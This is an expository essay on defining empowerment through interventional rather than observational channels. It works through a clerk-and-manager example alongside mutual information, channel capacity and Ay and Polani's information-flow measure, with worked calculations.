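# Causal information flow versus mutual information in defining empowerment

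## Empowerment, mutual information and intervention

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent could affect what it later senses. It comes from information theory, and researchers have mostly used it to give a robot or simulated animal a goal when nobody has set it a task. The difficulty is knowing what an agent's actions cause. Suppose a clerk stamps every benefit claim "approved" or "refused". The stamp always matches what the applicant gets but doesn't affect it, because a manager made the decision and sent it straight to the payments office, which never looks at the stamp.

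The clerk has no influence over the payment. Switching the stamp on a few files would confirm this, because the money would still go out as before. But a statistic computed from the office records alone will still show a perfect link between stamp and payment. Distinguishing these two procedures requires a few definitions. Z is the manager's command, A is the clerk's action and O is the outcome.

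### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The entropy of a variable X is the average surprise at learning its value:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads one time in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits, because a guess of tails is usually right. We write h(p) for the entropy of a two-valued variable that takes one of its values with probability p, so h(0.5) = 1 and h(0.1) = 0.469.

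Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from observing another:

$$I(A;O) = H(O) - H(O \mid A)$$

Suppose A is a fair coin flip and O matches it 90% of the time. An observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about O before seeing A and 0.469 bits after, so the mutual information is 0.531 bits. Swapping A and O in the formula gives the same number. In the clerk's office, O always matches A, so the mutual information is 1 bit if approvals and refusals are equally common.

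A channel is a table of probabilities of each output given each input, and it leaves open how often anyone uses each input. Take the table with a 10% error rate. A sender who picks 0 and 1 equally often gets 0.531 bits across per use. One who sends 1 nine times in ten gets only 0.211, because the receiver could mostly have guessed, and one who always sends the same thing gets nothing across at all. The channel capacity is the best that any sender could do with the table:

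$$C = \max_{p(a)} I(A;O)$$

The channel capacity here is 0.531 bits. The concept comes from Shannon's 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which addressed the problem of reproducing at one point a message selected at another. Capacity depends only on the channel's table of conditional probabilities, whereas mutual information also depends on how often the sender uses each input.

Using every input equally often does not always maximise mutual information. Suppose two of three buttons light the same red lamp and the third lights a green one. Pressing each a third of the time gives h(1/3) = 0.918 bits. The standard way to find the maximum is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe in their survey, *Empowerment*. It starts from initial weights, typically equal, and repeatedly shifts weight towards inputs whose outputs differ most from the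 average output. With the three buttons, one round is enough. The weights become 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which makes the two lamps equally likely and gives the capacity of 1 bit.

### Causal graphs and the removal of arrows

None of these formulas distinguishes a cause from an effect. That requires a causal graph, in which each arrow stands for a direct influence and each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. The graph of the clerk's office has two arrows, Z → A and Z → O, because the manager's command influences both the stamp and the payment. This common cause makes them correlated. In a second office, the stamp triggers the payment (Z → A → O). In a third, the clerk looks up each payment after it has gone out and stamps the file to match (Z → O → A). All three offices could leave exactly the same records.

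Intervention can show which of the three graphs is right. To intervene on A is to set its value from outside, which in the graph means deleting every arrow into A, fixing its value and leaving all the other tables unchanged. If the payment then changes with the stamp, the stamp was triggering it. If the payment still follows the manager, one of the other two graphs is right, and intervening on O will show which, because the stamps will change only if the clerk looks up payments. Judea Pearl's *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995) puts a check mark over a variable set this way. The usual notation is now do(a), though several papers on information flow use a hat, â.

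According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention is an exogenous causal process with no essential connection to human action. A jammed stamp would serve just as well as an experimenter, provided that whatever jammed it had no other way of affecting the payments office.

There are now two channels from A to O. The observational channel p(o|a) records how often each outcome accompanies an action in undisturbed behaviour. The interventional channel p(o|do(a)) records how often each outcome follows when the action is set from outside. If Z is the only common cause, and O has no influence back on A, the two differ in one factor:

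$$p(o \mid a) = \sum_z p(o \mid a,z)\,p(z \mid a)$$

$$p(o \mid do(a)) = \sum_z p(o \mid a,z)\,p(z)$$

In the first line, seeing a stamp is evidence about what the manager decided, and that evidence affects the channel. In the second line, an outsider sets the stamp, so it is not evidence about the manager, whose decisions keep their ordinary frequencies. The two channels coincide when p(z|a) = p(z), that is, when the action doesn't depend on Z. Salge and colleagues therefore allow empowerment to be computed from ordinary observed data, provided the investigator can rule out any common cause of the action and outcome and any influence of the outcome on the action.

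### Empowerment as its inventors defined it

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire introduced empowerment in 2005. *Empowerment* begins with a loop between an agent and its world. At each time step, the agent's sensor S reads the world's state R, the agent picks an action A based on the reading, and the state and action together produce the next state. Unrolled over time, the loop is a causal graph with an arrow from each sensor reading to the action that follows it.

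Then they drew the graph again without those arrows. The agent in the second graph has "free will", as they put it: it can perform any sequence of n actions regardless of what it senses. They defined n-step empowerment as the capacity of the channel, in this second graph, from the sequence of actions to the sensor reading at the end:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a_t,\dots,a_{t+n-1})} I(A_t,\dots,A_{t+n-1};\,S_{t+n})$$

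This measure is open-loop because the agent fixes the whole action sequence in advance. In closed-loop versions, later actions can depend on what the agent senses along the way.

In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions leads to exactly one sensor reading, so no uncertainty about S remains once A is known, and the mutual information is just the entropy of S. That entropy is largest when all the reachable readings are equally likely, so empowerment is log2 of the number of distinguishable sensor states the agent can reach. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, works this out for an infinite square grid. The agent can step left, right, forward or back or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. It can reach 5 cells in one step, so its empowerment is log2 5 = 2.32 bits. Two steps allow 25 sequences, but many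 of them end in the same place and only 13 cells can be reached, so the value is log2 13 = 3.70 bits. For n steps it is log2(2n² + 2n + 1).

Adding a box to the grid shows that empowerment depends on which outcomes the agent can distinguish. Over five steps, an agent in the open can reach 61 cells, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. A fixed box blocks some paths and lowers empowerment nearby, to a minimum of 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box and sense its position, empowerment near the box rises instead, to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can end in the same cell with the box in different positions. If the agent can push the box but not sense it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. In the extreme case that Klyubin and colleagues give, an agent with a hundred actions and one perceived result has no control.

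This dependence on the agent's own senses is deliberate but optional. Klyubin and colleagues allow any function of the variables downstream of the actions to replace the sensor reading. If the outcome O replaces it, the formula measures the agent's influence over O, whether or not the agent ever finds out about it. The clerk example needs this version, because a clerk whose stamp did trigger payments would influence them even if nobody told him.

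### A causal definition from the start

Deleting the arrows into the actions is an intervention, even if it isn't written in interventional notation. Klyubin and colleagues, who introduced empowerment, knew this. They wrote that mutual information is symmetric "and is thus acausal", whereas capacity "requires complete control over X" and is therefore asymmetric and causal, and they cited Pearl on the point. Empowerment was thus a causal idea from the start, rather than a correlational one that causal theorists later had to repair.

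Still, it is a little hasty to call capacity causal, because maximising over inputs does not correct a wrong table of conditional probabilities. For the clerk, who can change nothing, the maximum is a full bit on the observational channel and zero on the interventional one. The causal content is all in the graph. Without it, the 2005 formula contains only an ordinary-looking conditional probability, p(s|a), and a reader who fills in the table from logs of an agent's normal behaviour will compute something other than empowerment, possibly without noticing.

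Later descriptions don't always guard against this. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) defines the channel as a distribution capturing the "probabilistic dependence" of observations on actions, which fits either reading. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) describe empowerment as a reward that maximises the mutual information between actions and their outcomes. Both descriptions are accurate if action and outcome have no common cause. Yiu and colleagues, who study how children learn about causes, tie empowerment closely to intervention, but they observe that the actions of real agents are not quite ideal interventions. An ideal intervention makes a variable independent of its earlier causes, whereas what a child or a scientist chooses to try next depends on what she already believes.

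Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv gave the fullest statement of the causal reading in *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), three years after the first papers on empowerment. They ask the reader to imagine removing the agent's controller, which leaves an "empty shell". A random source, unconnected with anything else in the system, then drives the shell's actions. Any correlation between this source and the sensor must therefore arise through the actions.

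Their experiment with a pole hinged to a cart illustrates the procedure. The only actions are 10-newton pushes in either direction, and the sensor reading is the pole's angle after ten pushes, sorted into 101 bins. For each starting position, they simulated all 1,024 sequences of pushes, including those no sensible controller would choose, and took the capacity of the resulting table. Beyond a critical tilt, empowerment drops abruptly to zero because the pole falls whatever the cart does. A record of a competent controller at work would contain few moments beyond that tilt, and it would mix the effect of each push with that of the tilt that prompted it.

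The dispute is therefore about which channel goes into the formula and how to obtain it. Because the free-will graph leaves out the controller, the rule by which an agent picks its actions, two agents with the same body in the same surroundings have the same empowerment, even if one of them only does what it is told.

A high empowerment value does not predict behaviour, because the distribution of actions that achieves the maximum doesn't model what the person will do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calls this distribution "a device for scoring the state". In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) distinguish potential empowerment, which is the capacity, from effective empowerment, which is the mutual information that a particular way of behaving actually achieves from a given starting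 state. They complain that people sometimes conflate the two. A hiker on a summit with many trails below has high potential empowerment, and a set of policies that sends hikers down different trails has high effective empowerment. This distinction is separate from the choice between observational and interventional channels, and a measurement can get either one wrong.

### What the agent knows when it acts

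So far there has been one table for each agent, but the effect of an action usually depends on the situation. In a 10 × 10 maze that Klyubin and colleagues mapped, one-step empowerment runs from 1 bit in a dead end, where the agent can stay or leave, to 2.32 bits where all four neighbouring cells are open. Computing the capacity separately for each state r of the world gives state-dependent empowerment, and weighting each value by how often its state occurs gives an average, written 𝔈(R). An agent rarely knows the full state, though. It may only know some context K, such as being in the northern half of the maze. Context-dependent empowerment is the same average taken over contexts:

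$$\mathfrak{E}(K) = \sum_k p(k)\,\mathfrak{E}(k)$$

The context-free value comes from lumping all the states into a single table before taking the capacity. Salge and colleagues give the order in which the three must fall:

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{free}} \le \mathfrak{E}(K) \le \mathfrak{E}(R)$$

A staircase light with a switch at each end shows how much an agent's empowerment can depend on what it knows. The light is on when the two switches are in different positions. The agent sets the lower switch, and the upper one is up or down with equal probability. If the agent knows nothing about the upper switch, either setting of the lower one gives light half the time, so its context-free empowerment is zero. If it can see the upper switch, it controls the light completely and its empowerment is 1 bit. If it instead gets a report on the upper switch that is right 90% of the time, it can set the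 light as it wants with a 10% error rate, and its context-dependent empowerment is 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits.

The left-hand inequality holds because knowing the context can't leave an agent worse off, since it could always ignore the context and make the context-free choice. The same reasoning gives the right-hand inequality when the context is a coarser description of the state. Klyubin and colleagues allow a variable to serve as context only if it is not an effect of the actions under study. The position of the upper switch qualifies, but the light doesn't, because sorting the cases by whether the light came on would hold fixed what the agent is supposed to be influencing.

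A context-free value of zero can therefore mean that the agent is powerless, or that it has plenty of control but doesn't know which action has which effect. The clerk is powerless, because even if he knew the manager's decision in every case, changing the stamp would not change the payment. His state-dependent empowerment over payments is therefore also zero.

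## How a shared controller makes a powerless agent look powerful

Suppose the clerk now takes down the manager's command Z over a bad phone line and stamps the wrong word on one file in ten. The command is equally likely to be either of two words. The payments office gets it directly and always follows it. In symbols, A copies Z with error probability 0.1, and O = Z.

Out of 100 claims, the manager approves about 50. The clerk stamps 45 of these "approved" and 5 "refused", and he does the reverse with the other 50. Payments follow the manager, so stamp and payment agree on 90 files. Anyone who sees an "approved" stamp can be 90% confident that the money went out, compared with 50% before looking:

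$$I(A;O) = 1 - h(0.1) = 0.531 \text{ bits}$$

Now an auditor takes the stamp away from the clerk and marks each file by tossing her own coin. The manager carries on as before, so half of the files she stamps "approved" are ones he refused:

$$p(O{=}1 \mid do(A{=}1)) = \sum_z p(O{=}1 \mid A{=}1,z)\,p(z) = (0 \times 0.5) + (1 \times 0.5) = 0.5$$

A "refused" stamp also gives 0.5. The two rows of the interventional table are identical, so no way of choosing stamps can transmit any information to the payments, and the causal influence is zero.

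The 0.531 bits measure how much can be learned about the ledger from the stamps, not how much influence the clerk has. If the payments office lost its ledger, an accountant could reconstruct most of it from the stamps. The version without errors is a common example in the literature. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) uses it to introduce intervention, and *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) finds 1 bit of mutual information and zero information flow between two copies of one coin toss.

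A shared cause can also make mutual information rank a variable with no influence above one that has some. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, model an ice-cream shop whose sales depend on the temperature and on whether the shop advertises. Warm weather also leads more people to wear shorts. The number of people in shorts shares 0.56 bits with sales, and advertising shares only 0.41, so an owner who relied on mutual information would try to get more people to wear shorts instead of advertising. But wearing shorts has no effect on sales, so the correct figure for it is zero. All 0.41 bits for advertising reflect real influence, because nothing in the model influences both advertising and sales.

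### Maximising over inputs

Maximising over inputs doesn't remove the false credit, just as it didn't for the clerk who made no mistakes. The observational table now has a 10% error rate, which gives it a capacity of 0.531 bits, the same figure we were trying to remove.

Payments match the clerk's stamps 90% of the time only because he takes his stamps from the manager. If he picked them freely, the match would drop to 50%. The maximisation treats his stamps as freely chosen but still uses the table with the 90% match, which would no longer be accurate.

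Maximising can even make the clerk look more powerful. The maximum runs over all input distributions, including the one in the records, so the capacity of the observational channel is never lower than the observed mutual information. In the example above they are equal because the clerk already uses both stamps equally often. Suppose instead that the manager is lenient and approves 90% of claims. An "approved" stamp then goes with a payment 98.8% of the time, while a "refused" stamp goes with a refusal only half the time, because the clerk stamps "refused" on as many approved claims as refused ones. The mutual information is 0.211 bits, and the capacity of the observational channel is 0.280 bits.

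The example of the lenient manager also shows that the observational capacity isn't a property of the clerk's position. The phone line and the payments office haven't changed, but the capacity has fallen from 0.531 to 0.280 bits because the manager behaves differently. The interventional capacity is zero under both managers.

The usual notation makes this easy to miss. A 2025 primer, *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, writes one-step empowerment as the maximum of I(S;A) over p(a), without showing whether p(s|a) is observational or interventional. Salge and colleagues put a hat on the input to mark intervention when they introduce the idea. A page later, they drop the hat from the formula for an agent's own actions and sensors, though they clearly still mean the interventional channel.

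### An agent with some influence

The clerk is an extreme case because his stamp does nothing. Suppose instead that he copies the manager perfectly, so A = Z, and the payments office follows the stamp half the time and the manager's direct command otherwise. Stamp and payment agree on every file, so the observed mutual information between them is 1 bit.

If an outsider sets the stamp, the payment follows it in the half of cases where the office looks at it. In the other half, the payment follows the manager, whose choice matches the stamp half the time. The payment therefore matches the stamp with probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The channel from stamp to payment has an error rate of 0.25 and a capacity of 1 − h(0.25) = 0.189 bits. Estimating the clerk's influence from the records overstates it by a factor of more than five.

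Varying the share of payments that follow the stamp shows how little the records reveal:

| Share of payments that follow the stamp | Mutual information in the records | Capacity under intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 10% | 1 bit | 0.007 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.189 bits |
| 90% | 1 bit | 0.714 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

If the clerk always follows the manager's command, all five offices produce the same files, so no amount of extra data of the same kind and no better estimator would distinguish the offices.

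The stamp decides half the payments but is worth only 0.189 bits, because nobody looking at a payment can tell whether the stamp or the manager decided it. If the office recorded on each payment which of the two had decided it, the figure would be 0.5 bits.

A higher figure is also defensible, because 0.189 bits is the context-free value and this clerk knows what the manager decided. If he stamps in agreement, the payment always matches his stamp, and if he contradicts the manager, it matches half the time. The capacity of this channel is log2(5/4) = 0.322 bits whichever way the manager decided, so that is the clerk's context-dependent empowerment. Both figures are interventional and differ only in what they assume the clerk knows, and both are far below the 1 bit in the records.

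### The same error without a boss

This problem also arises outside offices and armies, because the common cause doesn't have to be a person or give orders. In the perception-action loop of the previous section, the state of the world is a common cause of the action and what follows it for any agent that reacts to its surroundings.

A woman opens her umbrella when it rains and keeps it closed when it doesn't, but does the opposite one time in ten. It rains half the time, and the weather stays the same from one minute to the next with probability 0.9. The umbrella and the next minute's weather therefore disagree 18% of the time (a lapse with no change in the weather, or a change with no lapse), and their mutual information is 1 − h(0.18) = 0.320 bits. Someone who carelessly computed empowerment from a log of her behaviour would credit her with 0.320 bits of influence over the rain.

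Salge and colleagues avoid this in their context-free formula by weighting each state r by its overall probability, p(r). Averaging over a log of normal behaviour would instead weight each state by p(r|a), its probability given the action a, so rain would get most of the weight when the umbrella is open.

Observed mutual information can also understate an agent's influence, so it isn't a safe upper bound either. Suppose an unheated room is at 10 degrees on cold days and 20 on mild ones, each equally common, and a heater adds 10 degrees. A thermostat switches the heater on only on cold days, so the room is always at 20. Because the temperature never varies, its entropy is zero, and so is its mutual information with the heater. The heater looks useless in the recorded data because the thermostat uses it to cancel out the weather. If someone instead switches the heater by tossing a coin, the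 room will be at 10 or 20 degrees with it off and at 20 or 30 with it on. The temperature then reveals the heater's setting half the time, which gives a capacity of 0.5 bits. An agent that knew the weather would have a full bit.

An agent that records its own actions can learn more about their effects than a bystander can when those actions are independent of their usual causes, as an ideal intervention requires. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) applies this condition to AI agents that write to databases or run code, whose actions yield valid interventional data when it holds. Yiu and colleagues describe experimenting as looking for "high mutual information between actions and outcomes". That is right for an experimenter who varies one thing and leaves the rest to chance, but the woman with the umbrella would also find high mutual information. Her actions fail the independence condition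 because she opens the umbrella in response to rain, which is the usual cause of open umbrellas.

### When observed data are enough

Observed data can replace a separate experiment for each table if the action and outcome have no common cause and the outcome does not influence the action. Salge and colleagues call an action and outcome that meet this condition a causal pair. They state the condition without arguing for it, but examples show that both parts are necessary.

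The clerk with the bad phone line fails the first half of the condition, because his stamps and payments have a common cause. He meets the second half, because the payments have no effect on the stamps. The mutual information in the records is 0.531 bits, even though the stamps don't influence the payments. In the office where the clerk looks up each payment afterwards and stamps the file to match, stamp and payment have no common cause, but the second half fails because the payment affects the stamp. If he misreads one payment in ten, the mutual information is again 0.531 bits.

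Checking the dates rules out reverse influence for a single action, but in a sequence of actions, an early outcome can influence a later action. Suppose a coin toss decides Monday's payment and the clerk stamps Tuesday's file to match it, while separate coin tosses decide Monday's stamp and Tuesday's payment. No stamp influences any payment, but the two stamps and the two payments have 1 bit of mutual information, all of it from Monday's payment influencing Tuesday's stamp. Tsur and colleagues give the general result that, for two processes with no outside common cause, the average gap between observing a whole sequence of actions and intervening on it equals the information that passes from earlier outcomes to later actions.

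Salge and colleagues typically use a sensor reading taken after the last action, which keeps the early outcomes out of the target. They mention a variant with readings between the actions, but call its interpretation "slightly subtle". Using only the final reading still doesn't make logged behaviour safe. If Monday's payment influences both Tuesday's stamp and the balance at the end of the week, it is a common cause of the two, and the first half of the condition fails instead of the second.

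Records can also mislead through selection bias, which the condition as stated doesn't cover. Simoes and colleagues list it alongside common causes and mistaken direction. Suppose stamps and payments are independent coin tosses, and the archive throws out every file on which they disagree. Stamps and payments then match in every surviving file, giving 1 bit of mutual information. So the condition works only if the records include all the cases, or a sample chosen independently of how the cases turned out.

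### Recording the full state

This problem may not matter to a reader who works with simulated robots. If the log contains the full state of the world at every step, an investigator can compare different actions taken in the same state, which removes the false credit. When it is already raining, the next minute is just as wet whether the woman opens her umbrella or forgets it. Similarly, payment goes out on every claim the manager approved, whatever the clerk stamped. In both cases, the mutual information between the action and the outcome given the state is zero, as it should be.

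Much work in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, proceeds this way. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses state-dependent empowerment, the maximum of I(A;S′|S=s), where S′ is the next state. In *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) use the same conditional mutual information, with all actions equally likely, to detect when a robot arm can affect an object. On a simulated pick-and-place task, this measure scored 0.97 at distinguishing moments when the arm could affect the object from moments when it couldn't, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In their causal graph, the policy depends only on the state. Klyubin and colleagues had already allowed something similar in 2008 for systems whose whole state is observable at successive steps, such as simulations.

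The objection is stronger than this, because the log doesn't need to hold the full state. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) considers a robot that pushes blocks whose mass and friction nobody has recorded. If m stands for these hidden properties, h for the recorded history and a for the push, the two channels coincide under the same condition as before, now conditional on the history, which is p(m|h,a) = p(m|h). This means the choice of push gives no evidence about the hidden properties beyond what the history already gives. The condition holds when the robot chose its push from the recorded history alone, perhaps with some randomness of its own. Not knowing the mass then makes the prediction uncertain but doesn't bias it. The prediction becomes biased when whoever chose the push acted on information missing from the log. For example, a human operator guiding the arm might feel which blocks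 are heavy and push them harder, while the log holds only camera images. Hard pushes would then go with blocks that barely move, and the log would make pushing hard look less effective than it is.

I think this settles the matter for an agent that chooses its own actions in a simulator, where the programmer can see everything the policy reads, but not for a subordinate. Someone who studies the clerk can log the claims, stamps and payments, but those records don't include the manager's reasons for approving a claim, which the clerk's stamps depend on.

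Recording part of what the manager knows removes only part of the error. Suppose each file contains a means test, with passes and fails equally common, and the manager follows it 80% of the time. In the other 20% he decides against it because of something he heard on the phone. The clerk's stamp then disagrees with the means test 26% of the time, and the mutual information between stamp and payment, given the test, is h(0.26) − h(0.1) = 0.358 bits. Conditioning on everything in the file removes about a third of the false 0.531 bits, so the clerk still appears to have considerable influence over payments.

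The investigator could also obtain the manager's commands. This works for the clerk who makes mistakes, because his slips show what happens when stamp and command differ. For the clerk who copies perfectly, it can understate his influence. Once the command is known, his stamp never varies, so the conditional mutual information is zero even if half the payments follow the stamp. Yang and colleagues similarly note that a robot policy that always does the same thing in a given situation provides no evidence about the alternatives. The files contain no case in which the stamp contradicts the manager, so the investigator can't tell from them whether the payments office would have followed the stamp.

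## Ay and Polani's information flow

Someone who can set the clerk's stamp from outside can find out how the payments office treats every stamp, including stamps the clerk would never use. To express the result in bits, they must also decide how often to count each stamp. Empowerment uses whatever proportions give the largest result. In 2006 the mathematician Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani, one of the inventors of empowerment, defined a measure called information flow, which takes its proportions from the system itself.

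### Why a tracer doesn't work for information

Ay and Polani start with an analogy to tracing water. People put a dye or a radioactive substance into a river and look for it downstream. The river doesn't normally contain the tracer, so any that turns up must have come from where they put it in. To trace information the same way, an investigator would add random noise, unrelated to anything else in the system, at one point and measure the mutual information between the noise and some variable further on.

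Small random interventions don't reliably trace information flow as dye traces water, because amounts of information don't add up as amounts of water do. A little dye travels in the same proportions as the water, so it shows where all the water goes without disturbing it. Suppose a clerk's stamp decides whether each claim is paid, and an auditor secretly reverses one stamp in a hundred, chosen at random. If the clerk approves every claim, each refused payment reveals a reversal, and the reversals share h(0.01) = 0.081 bits with the payments. If the clerk instead approves half the claims at random, each claim has an even chance of being paid whether or not the auditor reversed its stamp. The reversals then share no information with the payments, even though the stamps still decide every payment.

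The auditor could replace every stamp with the result of a coin toss, which would give 1 bit in both cases. But the clerk who approves everything was sending no information to the payments office, so in his case the 1 bit measures the auditor's signal rather than his own. Ay and Polani therefore calculate the flow from the causal graph. The graph's tables give the effect of any intervention without anyone carrying it out, and the weights come from how the system behaves when left alone.

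### Causal independence and separation

Let A be the action, O the outcome and S any set of other variables. To impose S is to fix it by intervention while studying the effect of A on O. Ay and Polani call O causally independent of A, imposing S, if this equation holds for every a, o and s:

$$p(o \mid do(a),do(s)) = \sum_{a'} p(a' \mid do(s))\,p(o \mid do(a'),do(s))$$

The left-hand side is the probability of the outcome after someone sets both A and S. The right-hand side averages that probability over the values A would take if someone set only S. If the two sides are equal for every a, the value chosen for A does not affect the probability of the outcome.

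The equation has to hold even for combinations of a and s that never occur in practice, because an intervention could produce them. Causal independence also has a direction. In the office where the stamp triggers the payment, the stamp is causally independent of the payment, because changing a payment by hand doesn't change the stamp, but the payment is not causally independent of the stamp.

An investigator can test for independence from the graph's arrows alone. For ordinary statistical independence, the test is d-separation, which considers every path between two variables, whichever way its arrows point. A set of variables S blocks a path if it contains a variable on the path where two arrows do not meet head to head. A variable where two arrows do meet head to head blocks the path unless S contains that variable or one of its effects. S d-separates two variables if every path between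 them is blocked.

The lecture notes of Niemiro (2024), in *Probabilistic and Graphical Models of Causality*, give everyday examples. An evening in the pub can lead to waking up with a headache and in galoshes. The headache is evidence about the galoshes, except to someone who already knows about the pub. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, but both set off the alarm, so once the alarm rings, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely.

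Ay and Polani's test, ud-separation (for "unidirectional"), considers only directed paths, which follow the arrows from cause to effect. S ud-separates O from A if every directed path from A to O goes through S. No directed path leads from the headache to the galoshes or from earthquakes to burglaries, so both pairs are ud-separated regardless of which other variables are known. If S d-separates two variables, it also ud-separates them, because arrows never meet head to head on a directed path, so only a member of S can block it.

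Verma and Pearl proved in 1988 that S d-separates O from A exactly when A and O are independent given S under every choice of tables for the graph. In their main theorem, Ay and Polani prove the causal counterpart, that S ud-separates O from A exactly when O is causally independent of A, imposing S, under every choice of tables.

In one direction of the proof, every directed path from A to O goes through S, so fixing S cuts A off from O. The variables that A can still affect have no effect on O, so they drop out of the sum. In the other direction, some directed path avoids S. The tables can be chosen so that each variable on that path copies the one before it. The value of A arrives at O unchanged, so O isn't causally independent of A.

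### The formula

Information flow measures how far a system departs from causal independence, in bits:

$$I(A \to O \mid do(S)) = \sum_s p(s) \sum_a p(a \mid do(s)) \sum_o p(o \mid do(a),do(s)) \log_2 \frac{p(o \mid do(a),do(s))}{\sum_{a'} p(a' \mid do(s))\,p(o \mid do(a'),do(s))}$$

The flow imposing S is an average over the values s of S, weighted by p(s), the probability of s in the undisturbed system. For each s, a first intervention sets S to s, and A then follows the distribution p(a|do(s)). A second intervention keeps S at s and sets A at random according to that same distribution. The flow for that s is the mutual information between the settings of A and the outcome. The fraction inside the logarithm compares the two sides of the equation for causal independence, so the flow is zero if they always agree.

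The formula for information flow has the same form as conditional mutual information, except that it includes interventions. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) points out that removing all of them leaves ordinary mutual information. Ay and Polani show that the two measures are equal for a single chain of states in which each state depends only on the one before. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020), which uses information flow to explain a classifier's output, proves that information flow and conditional mutual information are equal in its causal graph.

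The formula gives the total flow from A to O by all routes when no other variable is imposed, and only the direct effect when every other variable is imposed. Lizier and Prokopenko (2018), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, note that imposing all the other direct causes of O is enough to isolate the direct effect.

The weight p(a|do(s)) is easy to confuse with the observed p(a|s). Suppose the manager sends a fair binary command Z to two clerks, whose actions A1 and A2 both copy it perfectly. In the records, A1 always equals A2. But if an outsider sets A2, the other clerk still copies the manager, so A1 takes each value with probability 1/2. The flow from A1 imposing A2 therefore gives half its weight to cases in which the clerks disagree, which never appear in the records. Lizier and Prokopenko note more generally that averaging over observed cases would leave out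 the contribution of unobserved combinations.

### The diamond

A machine now compares the two clerks' copies. Its output is O = A1 XOR A2, which is 1 (a raised flag) if the copies differ and 0 if they match. The graph is a diamond, with arrows from Z to both clerks and from both clerks to O. Since both copies are always right, the machine never raises a flag.

| Variables | Mutual information | Information flow |
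|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| A1 and A2, given or imposing Z | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Z and O | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Z and O, given or imposing A2 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| A1 and O | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| A1 and O, given or imposing A2 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Ay and Polani use this graph to show that correlation and flow can disagree in both directions. The clerks' actions, like the two copies of one coin toss, share 1 bit with no flow between them. The manager's command and the flag show flow without correlation. The flag never varies, so no observation can reduce uncertainty about it, and I(Z;O|A2) = 0. Yet the flow from the command to the flag is 1 bit when A2 is imposed. If someone holds the second clerk's copy at "approved", the first clerk still copies the manager, so the flag goes up on exactly the claims the manager refuses.

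The same tables give the flow from A1 to the flag. Suppose an outsider sets the first clerk's copy to "approved". The second clerk's copy still follows the manager, who refuses half the claims, so the machine flags half the files. Setting the copy to "refused" gives the same result. The flag is therefore independent of the value she chose, and the total flow is zero. If she also holds the second clerk's copy fixed, the first clerk's copy can be inferred exactly from the flag. That copy is still "approved" on half the files when only A2 is set, so the flow with A2 imposed is 1 bit.

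It's odd to conclude from the zero total flow that the first clerk makes no difference, because the flag stays down on every file when he is left alone and goes up on half of them when an outsider sets his copy blindly. Niemiro uses a train example to make this objection to Ay and Polani's definition. One train leaves Undover on either of two tracks. A minute later, a train leaves Andover in the opposite direction and always takes the other track. If someone sets the Andover train's track without checking which one the first train took, the trains crash half the time, whichever track that person picks. Crashes are therefore causally independent of the choice of track under Ay and Polani's equation.

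Niemiro's stricter definition requires p(o|do(a),do(s)) to equal p(o|do(s)), so setting A must give the same result as leaving it alone. The trains fail this test because they never crash without the intervention. He thinks the disagreement is about what we mean by causality and isn't a technicality.

Unlike information flow, causal information gain reflects the effect of setting the action at all. It is the entropy of the outcome in the undisturbed system minus its average entropy after someone sets the action. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) works out its mathematics. For the first clerk and the flag, the gain is 0 − 1 = −1 bit, because interfering with him makes a predictable flag unpredictable. Information flow can't be negative. It compares the possible settings with one another, so it leaves out any effect they all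 share.

I think Niemiro is right that the equation leaves something out, though the omission is defensible when measuring control. Someone who sets the Andover train's track without knowing where the other train is can cause crashes but can't choose whether one happens. A dispatcher who can see the other train has a full bit of control, as with the staircase light, and context-dependent empowerment counts that bit.

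### Two offices with the same records

Flow can also distinguish systems that produce identical observational data. Suppose the manager and the two perfect clerks remain, but O is now a payment instead of a flag. In the copying office, the payment always matches A1, regardless of A2. In the tie-break office, the payment matches A1 and A2 if they agree, and a coin toss decides it if they don't. The clerks always agree, so nobody ever tosses the coin. Both offices therefore produce the same files, in which Z, A1, A2 and O are always equal.

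The conditional mutual information I(A1;O|A2) is zero in both offices, because anyone who knows one clerk's copy already knows the payment. To get the flow from A1 imposing A2, hold A2 at "approved" and let A1 be a fair coin. In the copying office, the payment follows A1 exactly and the flow is 1 bit. In the tie-break office, the payment goes out for certain if A1 is "approved" and half the time if it is "refused", which makes 75% overall. The flow is the entropy of the payment minus what remains once A1 is known:

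$$h(0.25) - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1\right) = 0.811 - 0.5 = 0.311 \text{ bits}$$

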